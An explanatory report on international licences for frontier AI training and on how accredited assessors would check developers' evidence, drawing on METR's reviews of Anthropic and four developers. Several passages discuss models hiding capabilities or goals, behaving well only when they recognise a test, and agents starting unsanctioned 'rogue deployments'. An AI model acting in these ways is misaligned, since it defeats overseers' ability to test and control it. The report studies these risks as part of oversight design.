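# Accredited third-party assessors and evidence for international AI licences

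## What an international AI licence would require and where assessors would fit

A company would need an international AI licence before training one of the most capable AI models. The licence would come from an international organisation, or from a government applying rules agreed by several countries. The licensing body would need evidence that the company's plans are safe and its security adequate, and most of that evidence would come from the company's own files. One way to check it is to use accredited third-party assessors. These are private organisations, separate from both the company and the licensing body, whose competence a recognised authority has confirmed. Manufacturers, shipowners and listed companies already pay such organisations to examine their products, ships and accounts. Whether this would work for AI depends largely on what the licence would require and who would decide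 whether to grant it.

Training produces an AI model. A developer runs a very large quantity of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its predictions improve. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier training run is large enough to yield a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. It typically lasts several months, and the developer can save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, at intervals and test them.

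*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US-only scheme modelled on aircraft certification, describes in detail what a training licence would permit. Any run above 10²⁶ FLOP would need a "training authorisation", which would specify the model's design, the timetable, the total computing power and the data centres the developer may use. The developer could train the model only on those terms, and would need a second approval, after further tests, to release it. The argument for requiring approval before training is that someone can steal a model before its release, and the developer can use it internally without telling anyone.

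### Where governments stood in late 2026

No international AI licence exists, but diplomacy in 2026 produced calls and declarations, some of which touch on outside testing. In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which GDN Online reported was meant for discussing how to set rules, not for forging a treaty. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. In the United States, by contrast, company leaders convened by President Trump signed an agreement that month that relies mostly on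 the industry regulating itself, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said the document lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The criticism seems fair on testing, because "where appropriate" leaves room to decide that testing is not appropriate.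 A licence would remove that discretion, since a developer could not start the run without examined evidence.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, speaking at a summit in Barbados (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and he named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that had earned trust because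 governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Regulators in all three fields require approvals before certain activities begin. In his reported remarks, Guterres did not ask for the same in AI or specify who would do the evaluating.

### Three designs for a licence

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, which would then license firms. Its model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. If a country's oversight falls short, the United States can bar that country's airlines. In the AI version, participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could stop selling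 advanced chips to that state.

To earn certification, a state might have to license large models (the report's example is anything above 10²⁴ FLOP), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Before building a model, a firm would send its home regulator details of the training procedure, data and hardware, and either the firm or a third party would evaluate the risks. An assessor would therefore work inside a national system. The international organisation would have little reason to read an assessor's report except to judge whether the regulator was doing its job.

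Secrecy is a large part of the reasoning, because international staff who scrutinised the most advanced firms would probably learn algorithms and training methods that rival states would want. Trager and colleagues allow one exception, for small states without the means to build a regulator, which could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from similar national regimes but gives the international body more power. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. National rules would tighten in stages. A developer would first have to notify its government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for the regulator's approval. Independent assessors could comment on the company's risk assessment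 or carry it out themselves. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, check companies' conduct against their published commitments and auditors' findings, and in time send its own auditors into data centres. States outside the regime would lose access to advanced chips.

Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times higher than the example in Trager and colleagues' report. OpenAI's GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, falls between them, so the choice of threshold determines how much work assessors would have. Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum. Under the second design, though, an assessor's report would have to satisfy an international agency as well as the home regulator, which is hard unless every country uses the same criteria.

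Under direct licensing, the international body would receive and decide applications itself. Trager and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a central inspectorate that would monitor all AI activity and refer violations to the UN Security Council. They are sceptical because referral to the Council is highly politicised and probably too slow for the field. IAEA inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would work mostly in the leading states. *Certified Safe* is a useful guide to checking applications, although its regulator is national. It proposes a board of officials and independent machine-learning experts that would check each application and could bring in more expertise for complex ones. An international body could delegate much of that checking to accredited assessors, but there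 would be no national regulator to catch a poor report.

### What an application would contain

The proposals differ in detail and ask for broadly similar evidence:

- **Compute plan.** The developer states how many operations the run will use, in which stages, on what hardware and in which data centres.
- **Security controls.** The developer describes how it will protect the weights from theft, perhaps on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND, on which, Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had yet reached level three.
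- **Risk assessment.** The developer sets out what it expects the model to be able to do, what could go wrong and why the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must.
- **Test results.** Before the run these can come only from earlier or smaller models, and during it they come from checkpoints.
- **Governance records.** Internal documents show who may approve or stop a run and whether the company kept to earlier conditions; Trager and colleagues would make a firm's licence depend partly on its documented past compliance.

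This file mainly concerns a model that has not been trained yet. An assessor can visit a data centre and check whether its doors are locked, but for the model, the assessor can only examine a forecast and the reasoning behind it. To make the forecast checkable, *Certified Safe* would require the developer to predict the model's scores on standard tests at several checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction. The developer would have to defend these predictions with data from earlier models and with scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link computing power to performance.

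### Assessment, accreditation, certification and licensing

Standards bodies use the term "conformity assessment" for showing that something meets stated requirements. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, distinguishes three types by who does the checking. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party assessment. A bank that tests the model before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has an interest as a user. An independent, accredited body carries out a third-party assessment, and only such a body may issue a certification.

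Four other terms are easy to confuse, but a hypothetical data centre can illustrate the differences. Suppose a licence requires the data centre to withstand attacks by professional criminal hackers.

In accreditation, an accreditor examines a security-testing company, confirms that its staff are competent and impartial, and recognises the company for this kind of work. The company then visits the data centre, attacks its defences and signs an attestation, which is a statement that the access controls met named criteria on named dates. In certification, the company also follows a published scheme, decides that the site as a whole qualifies, issues a certificate and returns later to check whether the site still qualifies. In licensing, the public authority considers the certificate along with all the other evidence and permits the developer to train a particular model there. The authority may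 refuse a licence even if the assessor is right about the data centre, because the risk assessment is weak or the developer broke its last licence.

In the formal vocabulary, accreditation is itself an attestation about the assessor. In forestry, for example, Trager and colleagues describe how more than forty organisations certify timber businesses against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and one accreditor, Assurance Services International, oversees them all. Kuch and Kirmes think the procedures for certifying AI are also largely in place, but there are no agreed measures of, for instance, what makes a model "robust".

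### The route of an application

No treaty sets out a route to an international AI licence, so the example below combines elements of the designs. It follows an invented developer in a country that has its own AI regulator.

The developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and assembles its file, which includes a forecast that, a third of the way through the run, the model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of the problems in a test of hacking skill. The developer hires an accredited assessor, and the two agree which claims the assessor will examine and against which criteria. The assessor reads the file, interviews staff, inspects the data centre and reworks some of the calculations behind the forecast. If the evidence does not support a claim, the developer must revise or withdraw it. The assessor then signs an attestation that names the claims, the criteria, the limits of the work and the level of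 assurance.

The national authority receives the attestation and the full file. It can question the assessor, repeat part of the work or reject the application. If satisfied, it sends the licensing body the attestation, its own opinion and a version of the file without the trade secrets. It might cover the most sensitive points in a private briefing. Trager and colleagues describe how states with secret intelligence on nuclear sites brief the IAEA's director general and a few chosen staff.

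The licensing body checks that the assessor's accreditation covers this kind of work and that the attestation covers every claim the rules require. It may order a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the assessment, and then it grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. Under Trager and colleagues' design, the process would end one step earlier, with a licence from the national authority. Direct licensing would remove the national authority from the process or give it an advisory role.

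Review would continue after training starts. Suppose the model scores 70 per cent at that first checkpoint. Under rules like those in *Certified Safe*, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. The regulator would raise the security requirements if the new forecasts pointed to much greater capability, and in an extreme case could halt the run. Because the assessor's attestation would rest on a failed forecast, a sensible licence would require a new attestation.

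### Who could examine the evidence

Private assessors are the first candidate, and the main argument for them is that one examination can serve many countries. Kuch and Kirmes explain that accreditation lets members of the World Trade Organization recognise a foreign assessor's results as equivalent to those of their own assessors, which spares companies the cost of repeating the work in each market. A developer that trains a model in one country and sells it in fifty would have an interest in this arrangement, and would usually also pay the assessor.

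Government institutes, such as the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up, have an advantage in keeping information secret. Trager and colleagues want each state to oversee its own firms so that sensitive knowledge stays in the country. Governments also know things that private firms do not. Belfield notes that a developer trying to protect its weights from a hostile state may need advice and support from its own country's intelligence services. These advantages do not show how thorough the institutes' reviews are.

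Other governments would have the most reason to trust assessments by the licensing body's own staff. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared its inspections to an elevator company's regular checks, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had done the inspecting might be less credible. Governments may have similar doubts when another country's national institute approves that country's national champion. International monitors would also apply similar standards everywhere, which Trager and colleagues consider an advantage for states worried that their rivals regulate less strictly.

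A licensing scheme can use more than one kind of assessor. Belfield would use private auditors for risk assessments, government institutes for much of the model testing, and eventually the international agency's own auditors for data centres.

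## How an assessor turns a developer's file into an attestation

An assessor has to turn the developer's file into a statement they are willing to sign. AI has no agreed procedure for this, so the assessor would probably borrow one from accountants. The best candidate is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the accounting profession's international auditing standards. It covers checks on almost any statement, such as a company's sustainability report, except past accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the access and tests that a similar examination of a leading AI developer would need.

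### From the first meeting to the signature

The assessor and the developer first agree on the claims. An assessor can check a specific claim such as "Every account that can reach the weights requires a physical security key". "Our security is strong" is too vague to use, because two competent assessors could disagree about it without either being wrong. The IAASB requires criteria that different assessors could apply with reasonably consistent results. It also considers an engagement more likely to serve a real purpose if the people who will rely on the report helped choose the criteria, which is a good reason for the licensing body to write them.

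Before accepting the job, the assessor checks for conflicts of interest, such as shares in the developer or a friendship with the head of its security team. The assessor must also decline if the developer limits access so tightly that no conclusion seems possible.

Access is harder to settle. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the standard covers AI systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the code or the people involved. That is a serious gap for a training licence, because the process, code and people are much of what an assessor can examine before the model exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving assessors the same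 access as employees who do similar risk work and requiring the developer to explain any refusal.

The assessor could work on the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch the tests there, because it could then prepare its next model for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what developers and auditors have in place.

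The assessor then tests a sample of the records, because no one can check them all. Suppose 5 per cent of the developer's access records are wrong. If the assessor draws 60 at random, the chance that none of them is wrong is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so even a modest sample will usually reveal widespread carelessness. But suppose the developer has disguised one forbidden training run among 1,000 ordinary jobs. A random sample of 60 would include it only 6 per cent of the time, and if the developer has deleted the run from the list, no sample from that list will include it.

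Assessors usually repeat only some of a developer's model tests. They tend to rerun those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers in that industry group. Reruns often expose scoring errors, or scores that change when a question is worded slightly differently. Their results rarely match the originals exactly, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The assessor and developer should therefore agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy.

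Interviews show whether staff follow the written rules. For example, a policy may require two managers to approve each large run, but an engineer may mention that the managers sign the week's forms all at once on Fridays. Senior managers must also sign a statement that they have given the assessor everything relevant. This statement proves little by itself, and the IAASB requires the assessor to compare it with the other evidence.

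The assessor keeps notes that would let an experienced outsider understand the tests, the results and the difficult judgements. Without these notes, anyone back-checking the assessment would have to start again from the beginning. The developer then reads a draft and can correct factual errors, such as a wrong number of chips, but it cannot negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would record the developer's objections. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive details from the public report, and the assessor would tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

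The signed attestation includes a summary of the work. The lead assessor remains responsible for the whole conclusion, even where outside specialists did part of the work.

Under the IAASB's rules for accountants, an assessor who learns of new facts after signing must respond to them but has no duty to look for them. This works poorly for a training run that lasts months. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or be downgraded when one of them fails. They admit that there is no consensus on how much a model's capabilities must change before it needs reassessment. A licence could settle some of this in advance by naming other events besides a failed forecast that void an attestation, such as a move to another data centre.

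### Reasonable and limited assurance

The two levels of assurance differ in how much risk of error remains. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assessor reduces the risk of approving a seriously wrong claim to an acceptably low level and gives a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the controls met the criteria." In a limited assurance engagement, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion as a double negative, such as "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the controls did not meet the criteria."

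To give limited assurance about a data centre's access controls, an assessor might interview the security manager and read quarterly summaries of the entry logs. For reasonable assurance, the assessor would also examine the logs for randomly chosen days and test whether a former employee's pass still opens the door.

Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB treats the level as a matter of professional judgement, and limited assurance can mean anything from slightly more than trivial confidence to just below reasonable assurance. A licensing body should therefore read the assessor's summary of the work as well as the stated level. Two of the IAASB's rules would be useful in licensing: an assessor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, and a criterion too vague for reasonable assurance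 is also too vague for limited assurance.

### The four conclusions

An assessor who is satisfied gives an unmodified conclusion. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, written for company accounts, defines three alternatives, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept all three in its *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). The choice among them depends on whether the assessor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is confined to one part or "pervasive", meaning it undermines the whole. The responses in the last column are suggestions for a licensing body, since auditing standards do not deal with licences.

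| Conclusion | When the assessor gives it | What the licensing body should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence supports the claim in all important respects | Accept the claim at the stated level of assurance and decide the rest of the application |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a confined error or gap in the evidence | Read the exception, and grant a licence only if a condition can deal with it |
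| Adverse | The evidence shows that the claim is wrong in a pervasive way | Refuse the licence and require a new application |
| Disclaimer | The assessor lacks evidence, and the effect of the gap could be pervasive | Withhold the licence and find out why the evidence was missing |

A disclaimer should have the same immediate effect as an adverse conclusion, even though the assessor has not found anything wrong. In both cases, training should not start. Otherwise a developer with bad security would do better to deny the assessor access.

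When a client blocks access during an audit, the IAASB tells the auditor to ask management to remove the restriction and, if management refuses, to inform the company's board and look for other evidence. If that fails and the effects of the gap could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws if the law allows it and otherwise issues a disclaimer of opinion. Withdrawal would be a problem in licensing because the licensing body might receive no report while the developer quietly hired another assessor. The rules should require an assessor who withdraws to tell the licensing body why. The IAASB notes that some laws already require an assessor to report directly to a minister or the legislature when a client tries to limit the work.

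### AI Assurance Levels

Reasonable and limited assurance describe confidence in a particular conclusion. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to grade the examination of a whole company. At each higher level, assessors get more access, spend more time and are more suspicious of the company.

At AAL-1, an assessor spends a few weeks or months testing one AI system, mostly by sending it questions through the developer's interface. The assessor sees a few internal documents and relies largely on the developer's statements for the rest. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The assessment could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and would miss deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at $300,000 to $600,000.

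AAL-2 adds direct evidence about the company. Over several months, the assessor gets partial access to the model's internal workings, reads records of how the company allocates computing power, interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's own tests. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the assessor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-2 assessment might cost $1 million or more.

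AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. A lead assessor would stay for years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything. Automatic monitoring and detailed accounts of chip use would let the assessor state that no undisclosed run above a certain size took place. AAL-3 would expose most concealment, although a company could still defeat it by compromising the monitoring equipment.

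Under AAL-4, assessors would assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, check the chips for tampering and rely on logs that no one can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and think it may be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

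They called AAL-1 the peak of practice at the time because most outside assessors worked from public information and public products. Some developers gave assessors more under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, but only some very recent assessments had reached AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, once developers and assessors had agreed on standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property.

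The higher levels posed harder problems. An assessor would have to know that nothing was missing, yet an employee can carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Techniques for proving what a set of chips has computed needed more research. A single inspection would not be enough, because a company can switch off a safeguard the next day. The information that outsiders most need is also often the most sensitive, and secure hardware that lets an assessor test a model without learning its secrets had worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

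Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The evaluation organisation METR has since worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues report that one visit lasted three weeks and the other six days, and that both covered narrow questions. This is far short of AAL-3. The shortfall matters for an international licence because rival governments would want to know that a developer has no hidden runs, and an AAL-2 assessment cannot establish this.

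### Preparing evidence and attesting to it

A developer may need outside help with its file, such as a specialist firm to design a test of biological knowledge, repair the data centre's access controls or build the capability forecast. The Frontier Model Forum calls such help "supplementation", and someone else then has to check the evidence it produces. Outsiders can also check the developer's own tests or examine the model with their own methods, and either kind of work can support an attestation.

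Even honest people can miss mistakes when they review their own work, because a mistake that looked reasonable the first time will often look reasonable again when they reread it.

The boundary between assessing evidence and preparing it can be blurry. Reporting that a forecast ignores one of the developer's earlier models is assessment, but an assessor who then redraws the forecast is preparing evidence and should not attest to it later. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reviewing test methods early, while the developer can still improve them. This is sensible, but it involves the reviewer in design. A workable rule would let the assessor explain what is wrong but require the developer or another firm to decide how to fix it.

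To compare three arrangements, suppose a consultant builds a forecast from five earlier models and mistakenly leaves out a sixth, which was unexpectedly good at hacking. Including the sixth would raise the predicted score from 40–50 per cent to 55–65 per cent.

When the same firm advises a developer and assesses its file, the consultant or a close colleague reviews the forecast, already believing that the sixth model was a fluke. Changing that view would mean telling a paying client that the firm had sold it bad advice. The arrangement is quick and exposes the developer's secrets to fewer outsiders, but the resulting attestation is worth little. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it both audited and advised the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

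If one team in a firm builds the forecast and another reviews it, the reviewers may well ask about the sixth model. However, both teams share the firm's profits and probably its methods. If the firm's standard method discards unusual results, both teams will discard this one. A foreign government also cannot easily tell whether the teams really work separately.

A separate firm reviewing the first firm's forecast has no reason to defend it and may use a different method. But adding a second firm takes longer, exposes secrets to more people and takes up scarce experts' time. Two firms that regularly review each other's work might also go easy on each other.

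Separate firms still seem the right choice for any claim the licence depends on, because the delay is small compared with the harm a bad approval could do. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. Because experts are scarce, they suggest letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical tasks under a lead assessor without such ties.

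### An application with five claims

The hypothetical developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes five claims in its application, and the assessor cannot treat them all the same way.

**Planned compute.** The developer intends to run 50,000 chips for 145 days, which is about 12.5 million seconds. Each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer expects to achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

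50,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (12.5 × 10⁶) = 5 × 10²⁶

The assessor can attest to the hardware and the arithmetic as fact, because it can count the chips, time them on a sample job and redo the calculation. It cannot attest as fact that the developer will stop after 145 days, because that is a promise about the future. At the lower assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues expect assessors to rely largely on the developer's word that it is not secretly training another model elsewhere.

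**Security controls.** The developer claims that only current staff could reach the weights of its existing models during March. The assessor checks 60 accounts at random and finds three belonging to contractors who have left. The developer closes those accounts at once, but the control still failed in March. The assessor can attest to the remaining controls as fact, for that site and that month, with a qualification about the contractors' accounts. The attestation does not guarantee that the controls would stop every thief.

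**Completed tests of a predecessor model.** The developer reports that its previous model solved 31 per cent of the problems in a hacking test. The assessor reruns a quarter of the problems under the same conditions and gets 30 per cent, within the agreed margin. This confirms the score but does not show that the model could never do better. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests can show the presence of a capability but not the absence of hidden objectives or deception. The test record would be the same whether or not the model was concealing something.

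**Forecast capabilities of the new model.** No one can yet verify the prediction that the new model will score 40 to 50 per cent on the same test at the first checkpoint. The assessor can check whether the developer included every relevant earlier model, followed its stated method and calculated correctly. The assessor can also test the method on the predecessor. Using only data from older models, the method would have predicted a score of 27 to 36 per cent, and the actual score was 31. One success is modest evidence, because a bad method can produce a correct prediction by chance. The assessor can therefore attest that the method was reasonable, but not that the prediction will come true.

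An assessor should not attest to a developer's claim that its safeguards will be adequate to prevent a catastrophe. There is no agreed measure of "adequate", the model does not exist yet, and part of the claim is that the model will have no dangerous hidden aims. The criterion is too vague even for limited assurance.

One objection is that this leaves out what the public cares about most. The assessor can still supply useful facts, such as how many attacks on the predecessor the existing safeguards blocked. Methods that read a model's internal activity may eventually add more. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones, although the experimenters had more access than independent assessors usually get. Even with better evidence, a public authority must decide how much risk is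 acceptable.

The signed conclusion might read:

> In our opinion, given with reasonable assurance, the developer has correctly stated the hardware and calculations in its compute plan and the test results of its previous model, and its access controls met the criteria from 1 to 31 March, except for three accounts of former contractors. We give limited assurance on the method behind the capability forecast. Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the method failed to meet the criteria, but we do not predict that the model will perform as forecast. We give no conclusion on whether the safeguards will be adequate, which is outside our scope because no suitable criteria exist. This attestation lapses if the developer changes the data centre, the model's design or the compute plan, or if a checkpoint score falls outside the forecast range.

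The draft gives a separate conclusion on each matter instead of a verdict on the whole application. The IAASB allows this, and each conclusion can have its own level of assurance. The unanswered question about safeguards could force the assessor to disclaim an overall verdict. In audits of company accounts, the IAASB does not let an auditor disclaim the whole and approve individual parts in the same report. With separate conclusions, the licensing body still has the findings on compute and testing. It can make a fresh check of contractor accounts a condition of the licence, but it has to judge the safeguards itself.

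## What AI assessors can establish today

The closest existing equivalent of this imagined attestation is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Since 2025 METR has examined several reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that its models are acceptably safe. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it free access to their models. No licence depended on these reviews, but they show how much a cooperative developer will let an outsider see and which facts the outsider still has to take on trust.

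### The 2025 pilot review

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. METR, which assessed the report, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

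The review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and samples of data from earlier tests. The METR team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

METR then wrote an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its conclusion to depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. Two of the assumptions were that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to draw out the best performance the company had seen. An assessor could test a model for months without learning whether either was true. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

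Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

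So the checklist can catch a cooperative company's honest mistakes, but it would be much less effective against a company prepared to lie. METR planned to check the answers in private interviews with employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's in substance. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much it had increased computing power between models.

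Anthropic read the review under a non-disclosure agreement before it was published. Anthropic changed nothing, but METR could not publish the checklist answers. A licensing body could have treated the review as limited assurance about two finished models, but could not have used it to enforce a compute threshold, because the compute estimate relied on the developer's own statements.

### The March 2026 review

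METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and took four weeks. Anthropic again supplied the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it found several of the supporting claims weak.

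Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not yet do a junior researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could be made to do so within three months. Three had at first thought this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended rigorous tests instead.

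The assessors were also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. A model that recognises a test as artificial may behave well only during the test. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It added that it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

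Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's whole review but did not. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR also listed the two significant and six minor criticisms it had dropped after Anthropic revised its report. A licensing body would want such a list because it shows which claims the developer corrected during the review.

METR's review leaves doubt about whether a model can fool its tests, and that doubt affects every result those tests produce. Although the review resembles a qualified conclusion, a licensing body would do better to treat METR's uncertainty on that question as a disclaimer and ask for new evidence. It would also have to decide before training, without weeks of public use to reassure it.

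METR does not always agree with the developer's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI-automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was another staff survey, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other joint projects.

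### A pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

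None of the companies could veto the public report, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers. It was slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

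That candour makes the report easier to interpret, but the report would be a poor basis for a licence. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, whereas a licensing body has to decide on each company individually. It would also need to know whether an applicant had withdrawn from an assessment.

### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR's deepest published look inside a developer examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal training data and unreleased models' test scores. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this was more access than METR had expected,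 although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, a composite of many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny adds that METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

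Readers could not check most of this. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

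The access did let METR compare a public statement with a private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, the company gave a best estimate of slightly under two and conceded that the true figure could be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

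A licensing scheme would employ assessors to find discrepancies like this one. No outsider could have found it in the public report. However, it was not found until November, and the models dated from July.

A licensing body could have concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably accelerated a great deal, but it could not have determined exactly how much. Suppose a licence required stronger security once research ran at twice its old pace. With estimates this uncertain, a developer could honestly report a speed-up of less than two times, while its assessor reported about two. The rule would have to cover cases where the range of estimates includes the threshold, and the cautious choice is to treat the threshold as crossed.

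The redactions would cause a further problem in an international scheme, because Trager and colleagues want to withhold from international staff material that could speed up rival developers. The developer's home government could demand to see this material, but the licensing body would probably have only a conclusion and a list of the missing evidence, as METR's readers did in November.

### Embedded evaluators

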